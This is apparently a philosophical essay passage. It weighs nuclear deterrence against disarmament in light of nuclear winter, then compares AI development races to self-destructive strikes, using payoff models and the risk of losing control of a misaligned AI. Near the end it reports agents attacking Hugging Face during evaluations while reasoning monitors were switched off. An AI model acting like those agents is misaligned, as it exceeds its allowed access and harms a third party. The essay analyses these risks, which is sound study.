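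McMahan saw that the benefit of being alive could not fully explain why extinction would be the worst outcome. Failing to settle a second planet might prevent as many lives as extinction on Earth, but it seems far less bad. He therefore added the loss of a continuing culture and of the meaning that present lives draw from it. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, accepts three of McMahan's points but thinks he has not established a fourth that his account needs.

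The point about identity also complicates the charge that deterrence is unfair to later generations. In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall argues that, if defenders of deterrence are right, the policy gives the living a better chance of dying naturally but leaves later generations to deal with the aftermath of a war. Most people born long after such a war would owe their existence to it, so it is hard to say that it made them worse off. McMahan's example suggests that the policy could still be wrong.

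It is unclear how much this should affect the case against deterrence. Later climate studies have made extinction look very unlikely, and McMahan himself thought it enough that a large war would leave fewer people with worse lives. The figure of 500 trillion future people also makes avoiding war more important without showing which policy is safer. If deterrence makes a great war even slightly less likely, those people count in its favour. Nye declines to add up centuries of unknown people. He thinks the living owe their successors roughly equal access to life and liberty, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk.

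### Nye and his critics

Nye conditionally defended deterrence in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) and again in 2023. He judges a policy by its intentions, means and consequences together, and draws five maxims from the just war tradition: self-defence is a just but limited cause; governments should never treat nuclear weapons as normal; they should minimise harm to innocent people; they should reduce the risk of nuclear war now; and they should reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons over time. He counts defending allies as self-defence, partly because it discourages them from building their own bombs.

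Some critics consider this pointless because nuclear war must come eventually, just as a coin tossed often enough must land heads. Nye replies that the risk in one year depends on what happened in earlier years. For example, the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 made war less likely in 1963. He cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who calculated that if the risk is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth every year, the total for all time is only 5 percent. Nye thinks people can live moral lives with that level of risk.

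The arithmetic is right (0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05), but it depends on the annual risk falling by a fifth every year forever. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, the chance of war within 40 years would be about 33 percent. Even a 5 percent chance would look worse to people in a neutral country. If the war were the largest in Xia's study, that chance would mean an expected 265 million people without food.

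Nye also rejects the theologian Paul Ramsey's comparison of deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers to make people drive carefully. Nye answers that citizens do not suffer the anxiety those babies would. This reply seems weak, because a baby who slept through the journey would be in just as much danger.

In one of three replies published alongside Nye's essay in 2023, Scott Sagan accepts deterrence but wants to separate it from mass killing. He would threaten an enemy's forces and leaders, and would refuse to attack civilians even after an enemy had killed American ones. He points out that when North Vietnam tortured American prisoners, few people argued that the United States could rightly torture North Vietnamese prisoners, and he thinks the same principle should apply to attacks on cities. Using smaller warheads away from cities would also produce much less smoke. But leaders mostly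 live and work in capitals, so his plan could still set Moscow on fire.

Weiner doubts that deterrence is necessary. She regards it as a choice that institutions pass on by habit and never compare with the alternatives. This is a good reason to compare them, but it does not show which is better.

Rohlfing's criticism is the most relevant to nuclear winter. Nye wrote in 2023 that global warming had replaced nuclear winter as the planet's greatest existential threat, and Rohlfing objects that he did not address how far the effects of a nuclear war would reach. She likes his five maxims but thinks deterrence can't satisfy them. A credible threat requires governments to plan and rehearse nuclear strikes like any other military operation, and a large war could starve billions of innocent people. She calls for a system whose failure could not end civilisation, and concludes that possessing nuclear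 weapons is itself immoral. Her argument is strong against arsenals of thousands of weapons, but against a few dozen it would have to rely more on the harm to people near the targets.

Nye, too, would prefer a bomb in the basement to bombs on the front line, and McMahan thought that a minimal deterrent had much to recommend it, at least for a time. Concern for neutral countries and for one's own harvests also favors a small arsenal. But an arsenal too small to destroy an enemy's forces has to deter mainly by threatening cities, which the principle of discrimination forbids. The threats that best respect that principle need many accurate weapons, and an attacker could use those weapons with the least fear for its own climate.

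## Does nuclear winter make giving up nuclear weapons less costly?

A government that gives up its nuclear weapons loses the ability to fire them and whatever protection they gave it against a rival's. Nuclear winter seems to make both losses smaller. If firing a large arsenal would ruin the country that fired it, the arsenal was worth less than its owner thought. A country without nuclear weapons also has less reason to fear a large strike if the strike would ruin the rival that launched it.

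McMahan came close to making this argument in his 1986 essay on future generations, which argues that complete American nuclear disarmament, backed by conventional forces, would be better than the deterrence of the time. He wrote it in the spring of 1983, before the TTAPS study appeared, and later added a note that nuclear winter had strengthened his case. The essay already addressed the suggestion that the Soviet Union might strike a disarmed United States to stop it from rearming. McMahan replied that the Soviet Union would have to destroy all American nuclear reactors, and that the resulting worldwide fallout would surely deter it. The same reasoning applies to any attack that burns many cities, because the smoke would harm the attacker too.

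A disarmed country cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, so in the earlier notation *p* is zero. Leaving aside conventional resistance, a calculating attacker then holds back only if *s*, the climatic harm from its own strike, exceeds its gain *G*. How much this protects the disarmed country depends on the size of the attack it has reason to fear.

### Coercion with a few weapons

In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on a country that had none, with no noticeable effect on the climate. A government that wanted to coerce a disarmed rival today could destroy one port and threaten to destroy another. Even ten burning cities would put only about a third of a teragram of soot into the stratosphere, at the rate in the largest war Xia modeled. That is less than Robock and Zambri estimated for the 1945 fire raids on Japan, and they could not detect any cooling from those raids.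 For an attack of this size, *s* is practically zero.

McMahan accepted that the real objection to disarming was coercion, in which the Soviet Union would use selective strikes, or the threat of them, to force a surrender. He thought it would have no defensive reason to attack a country that no longer threatened it, and that an attack out of sheer malice was improbable. He expected several things to discourage coercion too: the United States would almost certainly try to rebuild its weapons, other frightened countries would build their own, and the Soviet Union would find a large and hostile population nearly impossible to control.

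These points are reasonable, but none of them depends on nuclear winter. Nuclear winter strengthens McMahan's case by making a large war worse, which is a reason to want fewer weapons. It does very little to make blackmail harder, because it protects a disarmed country mainly from an attack on hundreds of its cities, and a rival that hoped to dominate the country would have little reason to burn them.

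### Whether the rival believes it

Even that protection works only if leaders accept the science. Seth Baum (2015), a researcher on global catastrophes, points out in *Winter-Safe Deterrence* that a deterrent must be visible, because nobody can be deterred by something they do not know about. A rival's satellites can count missiles, but they cannot observe the smoke from a future war, and official American and Russian policy still does not take that smoke into account.

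John Ahearne, a vice president of the research institute Resources for the Future, doubted that the prospect of nuclear winter would sway the governments that mattered most. In an article for Resources, based on a talk he gave in March 1985, he argued that most officials in Washington and Moscow already expected a nuclear war to be a disaster for several countries and gave preventing it the highest priority. Anyone who thought such a war was winnable would learn that a first strike could devastate their own country, but he wondered whether anyone believed this. He thought the news mattered far more to countries such as India and Brazil, which might have hoped that distance would protect them.

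Ahearne was describing a world in which both superpowers were armed. Soviet officials expected a disaster largely because the United States would fire back. If the United States had disarmed, they would no longer have had to fear retaliation, and the smoke from their own strike would have become an important new restraint on a large attack. The nuclear winter finding would therefore have mattered more to Soviet leaders than before, provided they believed it. An American president who disarmed would have been relying on that belief, and the risk would have been greatest if only the United States took nuclear winter seriously.

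### An arsenal that nobody would sensibly fire

Nuclear weapons can also be useful to a country that would be mad to fire them because, as Bundy argued, a rival cannot be sure what would happen. Even if using them would be suicidal, it does not follow that having them is worth little.

This is a good argument against going straight to zero but a poor one for keeping a large arsenal, because a few hundred warheads that could survive an attack create nearly the same doubt as several thousand. Baum found estimates of the smallest sufficient deterrent ranging from ten survivable weapons to 1,700, with most between about 100 and 500. Pearce and Denkenberger settle on 100. Rendall (2007) expects a minimum deterrent to be as stable as a large one. He wants Russia and the United States to cut their arsenals deeply, and Britain and France to consider giving theirs up.

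Nuclear winter therefore removes most of the value of a country's thousandth warhead but little of the value of its fiftieth. A country that fired a thousand warheads in a war would do itself great harm, but one that kept fifty on submarines would still have most of the protection that deterrence offers against an attack on its cities.

### Two countries with 3,000 warheads each

Suppose that countries A and B each have 3,000 warheads, and that a climatic catastrophe follows whenever more than 1,000 explode, whoever fires them.

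| | A's warheads | B's warheads | Is a catastrophe still possible? | Who could cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 3,000 | Yes | A alone, B alone, or both together |
| A goes to zero | 0 | 3,000 | Yes | B alone |
| Both cut to 400 | 400 | 400 | No | Nobody, since all 800 are below the threshold |
| Only A cuts to 400 | 400 | 3,000 | Yes | B alone, or both together |

If A disarms, its own weapons can no longer ruin its harvests, but B's still can, so both sides must cut their arsenals to rule out nuclear winter.

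The table shows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, and A's disarming helps most by making nuclear winter less likely. Suppose B fires 700 warheads after a false alarm. If A still has 3,000 and answers with 700, 1,400 explode and both countries starve. If A has none, the total stays at 700, and A suffers terribly but the climate does not pass the threshold. McMahan made the same argument without relying on climate effects. American disarmament would end accidental American launches and stop an accidental Soviet launch from growing into a war. It would also leave many Soviet warheads without a purpose, because they were aimed at American silos and bomber bases.

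If A keeps 400 warheads, it cannot cause the catastrophe by itself, but firing them in addition to B's 700 would bring the total to 1,100, which is above the threshold. To stay below the threshold in this case, A would have to keep, or at least fire, fewer than 300.

The danger to A of cutting alone depends on where it puts its 400 warheads. If each is in its own silo, B would need 800 to 1,200 warheads to destroy them by Sagan's rule of two or three per target. That number is close to the threshold in the example. If A instead puts ten warheads on each of 40 missiles, B would need only 80 to 120. Sagan therefore thought the superpowers might have to take the multiple warheads off their missiles as they reduced their arsenals. Warheads on submarines that B cannot find would be safer still.

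A limit for each country is not enough either. If A and B both stopped at 600, neither could cross the threshold alone, but together they could. If they both stopped at 400, a third country with 300 warheads would bring the total to 1,100.

Scientists have not found a threshold anything like this sharp. If the 800 warheads left after the joint cut all burned cities, they would produce about 27 Tg of soot at the rate in Xia's largest war, enough to cause severe food losses in the northern nuclear powers. The "No" in the table therefore holds only if many of the warheads hit targets outside cities or less of the soot rises. If harm increases gradually, A's disarming is also worth a little more than the table suggests, because disarming halves the number of warheads in the worst possible war. But B's 3,000 warheads could still produce around 100 Tg.

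### The comparison of risks

Philosophers were already comparing deterrence with disarmament when scientists proposed the nuclear winter hypothesis. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* describes their problem as a choice between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a larger risk of Soviet domination, the lesser harm.

Lackey counted only lives in his 1982 article "Missiles and Morals". Let *N*₂ be the number killed in a two-sided war under deterrence, and *N*₁ the number killed in a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If *q*₂ and *q*₁ are the chances of these events, deterrence saves lives only if

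*q*₁/*q*₂ > *N*₂/*N*₁.

Lackey put *N*₂/*N*₁ at 15 or more. He did not believe that disarming would make an attack 15 times as likely as war was under deterrence, so he concluded that deterrence failed the test.

Smoke greatly increases *N*₂, which by itself favors Lackey's argument, but it can increase *N*₁ by a larger factor. Xia's largest two-sided war leaves 5.3 billion people without food. With the same amount of soot per warhead, a one-sided attack on cities with 1,100 warheads would produce about 37 Tg, which she estimates would leave 2.1 billion without food. If famine is all that counts, the ratio of *N*₂ to *N*₁ drops to about 2.5, and deterrence passes the test much more easily. A one-sided attack with 100 warheads produces less than 5 Tg and leaves fewer than 255 million people without food, so the ratio is above 20 and the test is harder for deterrence to pass than in Lackey's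 original version.

Nuclear winter therefore supports Lackey's conclusion if attacks on a disarmed country would be small, or if fear of the smoke makes large attacks very unlikely, which lowers *q*₁. It counts against his conclusion if a rival would burn hundreds of cities anyway.

Lackey himself used the finding in 1985 to ask how long deterrence would have to last. He supposed that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States. American drivers killed about 20,000 people a year, so they would take 10,000 years to kill as many. He doubted that anyone could expect deterrence to last that long without a catastrophe. If the winter killed 5.3 billion people, the figure would be 265,000 years.

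Gregory Kavka answered Lackey in a 1983 article, "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament". He had already proposed a rule for people who can rank the dangers but cannot put reliable numbers on them. As McMahan quotes it, they should choose whatever makes a disaster of either kind least likely. Kavka thought this favoured deterrence, even though deterrence risked the worse disaster. The rule does not take into account how much worse that disaster is, so a famine that killed billions more people would not change the choice unless the probabilities also changed.

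McMahan objected that Kavka had to make two assumptions. The first was that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament. The second was that nuclear war after disarmament was at least as likely as Soviet domination under deterrence. Nuclear winter makes the second a little harder to defend, because it makes a large attack on a disarmed country less attractive. It barely changes the chance of domination by blackmail, and McMahan conceded that keeping the weapons might be rational if domination were nearly certain.

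### Sagan's deep cuts

Sagan suggested only small unilateral steps, such as retiring some old weapons with very high yields, and never asked one superpower to disarm alone. He wanted the world's total to fall so low that no combination of computer failure, miscalculation and madness in high office could cause a nuclear winter. Cuts that deep would be more reliable than any appeal to leaders' fears, because they would limit the smoke a war could produce whether or not leaders believed the science.

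Sagan called for cutting nuclear arsenals by more than 90 percent. The diplomat George Kennan had proposed halving them and eventually cutting them by more than 84 percent, but Sagan thought this did not go far enough. Sagan's own figure looks too modest by his standards. A 90 percent cut in 18,000 strategic warheads leaves 1,800, near the top of his estimated range of 500 to 2,000 for the nuclear winter threshold. He also wrote that prudent policy would assume a threshold below that range, and getting under 500 would take a cut of more than 97 percent.

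Sagan thought deterrence would survive such cuts. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments had publicly described roughly a thousand warheads as an unmistakable deterrent, and he expected that considerably fewer would be enough because missiles had since become more accurate and reliable.

The plans under discussion differed mainly in speed. One, Build-Down, let each side modernise its weapons if it retired more old warheads than it added, with a minimum reduction of around 5 percent a year. Sagan calculated that under it the superpowers would not get back below the threshold until about 2020, which he thought too slow. He preferred a plan from Kennan and the retired admiral Noel Gayler, in which both sides would hand over the fission triggers of their warheads to a joint authority for use as reactor fuel. At a steady pace, this could have brought the total below the threshold by 2000. In January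 2026 there were about 9,745 usable warheads, nearly five times the top of his range for the threshold.

The smaller nuclear powers matter more as the largest arsenals shrink. Sagan noted that France's planned additions would put its arsenal alone near or above the threshold, and he hoped that Britain, France and China would follow the superpowers in reducing their arsenals after negotiations. He foresaw that a country with few weapons might build between 500 and 2,000 so that the great powers would take it seriously, but he thought other countries would detect such a build-up and probably reject it. China now has about 620 usable warheads, within that range, though nothing suggests that it chose the number because of the climate. After the Cold War, Sagan and Turco (1993), in *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era*, still called for massive reductions.

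### Baum's fifty weapons

Baum proposed a far lower limit of about 50 weapons for the whole world, each no larger than the Hiroshima bomb. He started from the scenario of a 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan, which the physician Ira Helfand had estimated would put two billion people at risk of starvation, not counting epidemics or further wars. Nobody knows how well people would cope. Baum argues that when civilisation might collapse for good, governments should start with a very low limit and raise it only as research rules out the worst cases.

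Baum chose the number by judging how cautious to be, rather than calculating it from a model of society. At the soot rate of the 100-bomb war, 50 such weapons would produce about 2.5 Tg, which he accepts could still do some harm. At the rate in Xia's India-Pakistan war with 100-kiloton warheads, 50 warheads would produce more than 7 Tg, so a treaty that limited the number of weapons but not their size could allow more smoke than the war Baum was trying to prevent. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) has proposed studies of how changes in numbers, yields and targets would affect the probability of nuclear winter, and a serious limit would need such studies.

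Baum would limit the whole world to 50 nuclear weapons. This would require cutting the present usable stockpile by 99.5 percent and would leave perhaps five to ten weapons for each of five to ten countries. When he wrote, North Korea was the only nuclear-armed country with no more than 50 weapons. It now has about 60, so each of the nine nuclear-armed countries has more than his limit for the whole world.

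Baum doubts that so few weapons would deter on their own. The lowest estimate he found is that deterrence takes ten weapons that survive an attack, and a country might need many more than ten to be sure that ten would survive. International inspection could make a surprise attack more tempting, presumably because inspectors would have to know where the weapons were. Countries with tiny arsenals would also aim them at cities, which produce the most smoke per explosion.

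He therefore looked for other weapons that could provide deterrence, and called the result "winter-safe deterrence". He reasoned that nuclear-armed governments are unlikely to give up their arsenals for the sake of the climate unless something else meets the same need. The candidates ranged from conventional forces to biological weapons, which an international convention bans.

The proposal was poorly received. Pandora Report's *New from the Biodefense Faculty* (2015) reproduces the opening of a debate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to which people had "vigorously disputed" it on social media. Most of the replies listed on Baum's *Debate Page* concern biological weapons. Critics argued that these weapons were unsuitable as a deterrent, that they might spread to other countries, and that taking them seriously could weaken the treaty against them. In his remarks on the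 dispute, Baum hoped that treaties were not so fragile that publishing an idea could damage them. He also admitted that he would have worded things differently if he had known that the convention's fortieth anniversary was approaching. The critics seem to have the better argument. A ban that most governments accept is very valuable, and Baum's scheme would have put it at risk for a deterrent that might not work.

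Lawful substitutes for nuclear weapons have the same drawback as Sagan's burrowing warheads, because a weapon is more tempting to use if it won't ruin the user's own harvests. Baum recognises a version of this problem in long-range conventional missiles. They might one day be able to destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, and a radar operator could mistake them for nuclear missiles.

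He also mentions an option that needs no new weapons, in which nuclear-armed countries pay for food stores, or for ways of producing food without much sunlight, in exchange for keeping their arsenals. This would not help people in the cities under attack, but most of the hunger in Xia's estimates occurs far from any target. A few years' grain stored in Nigeria would save lives there whether or not Russian or American leaders believed in nuclear winter.

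## Is building a misaligned AI like a strike that destroys the attacker?

A government that burned hundreds of enemy cities would probably ruin its own harvests even if the enemy never fired back. Some people who study AI see a similar danger in the competition to build the most powerful systems. A state or company might rush ahead of its rivals and then find that it could not control what it had built. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept, might have no reason to spare its makers, who would then suffer with everyone else.

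Most of these writers have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In the simplest case, only one country is building such a system. Let *V* be the value of having it under control, *q* the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and *D* the builder's loss if that happens. Building is worthwhile only if

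(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *D*.

This condition does not depend on a rival's retaliation, and neither does a nuclear attacker's choice between its gain and the harm from its own smoke. But the attacker would get both the gain and the harm, while the builder of an AI that might be misaligned gets only one of them. Building the AI is therefore a gamble, and whether it is also suicidal depends on the odds.

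*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, calculates how high *q*, the probability of catastrophe, must be before building alone is irrational. If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. People can disagree about these ratios too. One reader commented that fast progress might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever, which would make *V* enormous for that person.

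### How a race makes the odds worse

Competition can raise *q* even when every competitor fears a catastrophe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

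A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a team gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. But if there are *n* equally matched teams, it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

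*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more.

With *μ* and enmity (*e*) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to zero for two teams but is still 60 percent for five.

These figures assume that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If two teams with full enmity learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a close rival knows it can take few precautions without losing its lead. Openness alone may therefore not calm a race.

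Nobody knows the real value of *μ*, which measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also omits the choice of whether to build at all, and teams decide only how carefully to build. That missing choice is the one that matters most for the parallel with a nuclear strike.

Racing could raise *q* in other ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that secrecy would limit public debate about the risks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry most about AI that carries out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take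 a year, and people would have little time to notice that something was going wrong. They think a country that started this process at full speed would very probably lose control. This is an informed judgement, but they do not derive it from a model or a measurement.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a reply from supporters of racing, though they reject the overall case for it. The reply is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that such systems might eventually do much of the safety research themselves. If so, slowing down would delay the solution as well as the problem. This is a reasonable argument for continuing to build better systems, but it doesn't support skipping precautions to finish first.

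### The trap in the case for racing

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to develop AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for such a programme is self-defeating. It accepts the two main assumptions behind that case, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first.

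They identified three dangers that follow from these assumptions. Rivals that expected to lose their independence might attack the project before it was finished. The state might lose control of the system. If it kept control, the few people in charge would gain as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end democracy in the country the project was meant to protect.

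The second danger, loss of control, is the one that resembles a self-destructive strike. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but argue that the first assumption makes it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage has to arrive suddenly, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. A sudden jump in ability leaves little time to develop methods of control, and the methods that worked on weaker systems may fail.

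The claim about severity is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the meaning of "decisive". The claim about likelihood is weaker. Sudden progress may well be more dangerous than gradual progress, but many governments would still consider a risk acceptable if it doubled from 1 to 2 percent. Racing is self-defeating only if *q* is large enough compared with the alternative.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why the alternative matters. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States stops. That would end in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. A government concerned only with its own survival considers these two outcomes equally bad. It therefore goes ahead, accepting a 10 percent chance of human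 extinction to avoid a 20 percent chance of an outcome it considers equally bad.

Their solution is for both countries to stop. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough. The numbers are invented, though, and the result depends on them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would have to think there was more than a 50 percent chance that its rival would hold back.

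### The suicide region

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is much gloomier. It describes Washington and Beijing as stuck in a "suicide region", where each understands that the technology is unsafe but fears the other's success more. The finance researcher David Tan developed the mathematics in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares the expected outcomes for the first country to deploy AGI and for its rival.

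In the version where the winner takes everything, the leader pays an investment cost *I*, wins the prize *V* if the AI is safe, and suffers *D* if it is not:

leader = (1 − *q*) × *V* − *q* × *D* − *I*.

The follower wins nothing but suffers the same catastrophe:

follower = −*q* × *D*.

A country prefers to lead when the first expression is larger than the second. Since *q* × *D* appears in both, it cancels, leaving the condition *V* > *I* / (1 − *q*), which doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe. But deployment is worth more than nothing only when *V* > (*I* + *q* × *D*) / (1 − *q*), which is a much higher threshold. The suicide region lies between the two thresholds.

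If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, the investment is 10 and *D* is 100, a country will race for any prize worth more than 20, but it can expect a net loss unless the prize is worth more than 120. If *D* rises to 1,000, the country will still race for any prize worth more than 20, but the prize must now be worth more than 1,020 to avoid an expected loss. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which countries race at an expected loss.

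Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike normally survives. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, so *D* does not cancel out. The larger *D* is, the larger the prize has to be before striking makes sense.

The contrast is limited, because a government that expects a nuclear attack may discount the harm from its own smoke in much the same way. The cancellation comes from believing that the other side will act anyway, and people can believe that about missiles as well as about AI. Tan's follower faces *q* × *D* because the leader has already deployed. His model does not cover the case where both countries wait.

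Tan's model also understates how bad losing is. He describes defeat as a loss of sovereignty, but his formulas give the follower a value of zero if the leader's AI is safe, the same as if nobody had built anything. A negative value for losing would lower the first threshold and widen the suicide region.

Tan does not expect a limited AI disaster to stop a race, because learning that *D* is large changes nothing if *D* cancels out. This seems too pessimistic, since a disaster could also convince a rival's leaders to stop, and a country that held back would then no longer face the same catastrophe. His remedies change the payoffs directly. One would make anyone who deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit of twice *D*, though he admits nobody could afford this if *D* means global ruin. Another would share the prize with the loser. With an investment of 10, a *D* of 100 and even odds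 of catastrophe, his formula would give the loser about 45 percent.

### When racing is irrational

A fuller comparison allows the danger to differ between the two choices. Let *w* now be the chance of winning the race, *B* the value of losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI, and *r* the chance of catastrophe if one's own side holds back and the rival may go on. Racing yields

(1 − *q*)(*wV* + (1 − *w*)*B*) − *qD*,

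and holding back alone yields

(1 − *r*)*B* − *rD*.

Racing is the better choice only if

(1 − *q*) × *w* × (*V* − *B*) > (*q* − *r*) × (*D* + *B*).

The left side is the value of a chance of winning. The right side is the extra risk of catastrophe from racing, multiplied by how much worse a catastrophe is than losing.

Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing −50 and a catastrophe −1,000, and that each side has an even chance of winning. If neither side builds anything, both get 0.

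| Chance of catastrophe if we race (*q*) | If we hold back alone (*r*) | Value of racing | Value of holding back alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | −77.5 | −69 | Holding back |
| 10% | 8% | −77.5 | −126 | Racing |
| 30% | 5% | −282.5 | −97.5 | Holding back |
| 30% | 30% | −282.5 | −335 | Racing |
| 10% | 20% | −77.5 | −240 | Racing |

The first two rows differ only in how dangerous the rival is, and that difference reverses the choice. When racing carries a 10 percent risk, holding back alone is the better choice only if it cuts the risk to below about 3 percent. When racing carries a 30 percent risk, a cut to about 24 percent is enough, because the racer is less likely to benefit from winning.

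In the fourth row, restraint seems pointless because the rival would create the same danger by itself, so the country might as well try to win. Doubling *D* would make both choices worse by 300 and leave the difference between them unchanged, which is Tan's cancellation. This result comes from *r* being close to *q*, not from *q* being high.

The last row describes a government or company that believes it is more careful than its rival. Tan calls the added attraction of racing a "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference in risk, here 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the most reason to race. They may be right about their rival, but if both sides believe they are the more careful one, both race and at least one of them is wrong.

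Every value in the table is below 0, which is what each side gets if neither builds. With these numbers, a country that broke an agreement to stop and built alone at a 10 percent risk could also expect a loss, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. At a 5 percent risk, however, it could expect to gain 45, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties to hold.

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) helps to reconcile Tan's pessimism with Katzke and Futerman's hopes. In its model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and both suffer a loss if either accelerates. Suppose acceleration adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of coming first, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second. The expected gain from accelerating, before subtracting the loss, is then 0.2 ×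 80 = 16. If the loss to each country is below 16, each accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 16, both can safely stay at the normal pace.

Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will suffer the shared harm either way. The prospect of catastrophe therefore deters a country from starting a race but not from joining one. Tan explains the disagreement in much the same way, saying that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his own describes deployment once it is under way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared risks to a model of the competition could create conditions for cooperation.

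Other models differ mainly in their assumptions about what states want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when self-interest would lead two states to pause, and accounts for both the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence and the gap between the states' capabilities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses by this measure, but only because the measure leaves out catastrophe. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival seems immediate while misalignment lies in the future. That may accurately describe how leaders think, but it doesn't show that racing is good for them.

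Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They list five ways it could end in disaster: a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. These rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others. If each had an independent 3 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14 percent. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If the payoff were only 50 for winning and zero for losing, the gap between first and second place would shrink from 150 to 50, and the incentive to race would fall by two-thirds. They concede that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but think such certainty implausible, partly because a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

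### Sabotage in place of retaliation

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect fear of self-destruction to be enough to stop states from risking a misaligned AI. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials choosing between extinction and defeat might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the AI. If several powers did this, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

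Hendrycks and colleagues would instead rely on a threat from outside, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance can sabotage the project. It might start by spying, then secretly interfere with the AI's training, and as a last resort attack data centres with missiles. Rivals have a motive to do this because they would be in danger whether the project escaped control or succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major powers are already in this position.

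Sabotage would lower *w*, because a disabled project wins nothing. It would also lower *r*, because a country that holds back could stop its rival from finishing. This second effect is important because it addresses the belief that restraint is pointless. But the threat of sabotage works only if states can detect a dangerous project in time and agree on what counts as dangerous. Katzke and Futerman list such attacks as the first danger of a race, because they could start a war between nuclear powers.

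### How far the parallel holds

Nuclear weapons harm the climate only when used, so a country can own thousands of them for decades without causing a nuclear winter. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that people who fear AGI cannot draw this distinction, because for them "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country cannot keep an unfired AGI in reserve and switch it on after a rival has won. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The post replies that this figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

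Ash's distinction is useful but too absolute. Developers can stop at several points as they train a system, test it and decide how widely to release it. But testing carries its own risks. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an operation in which about 1,200 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during evaluations of OpenAI's systems. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody was running them during the tests. A warhead in storage poses no comparable risk, apart from an accidental explosion or launch.

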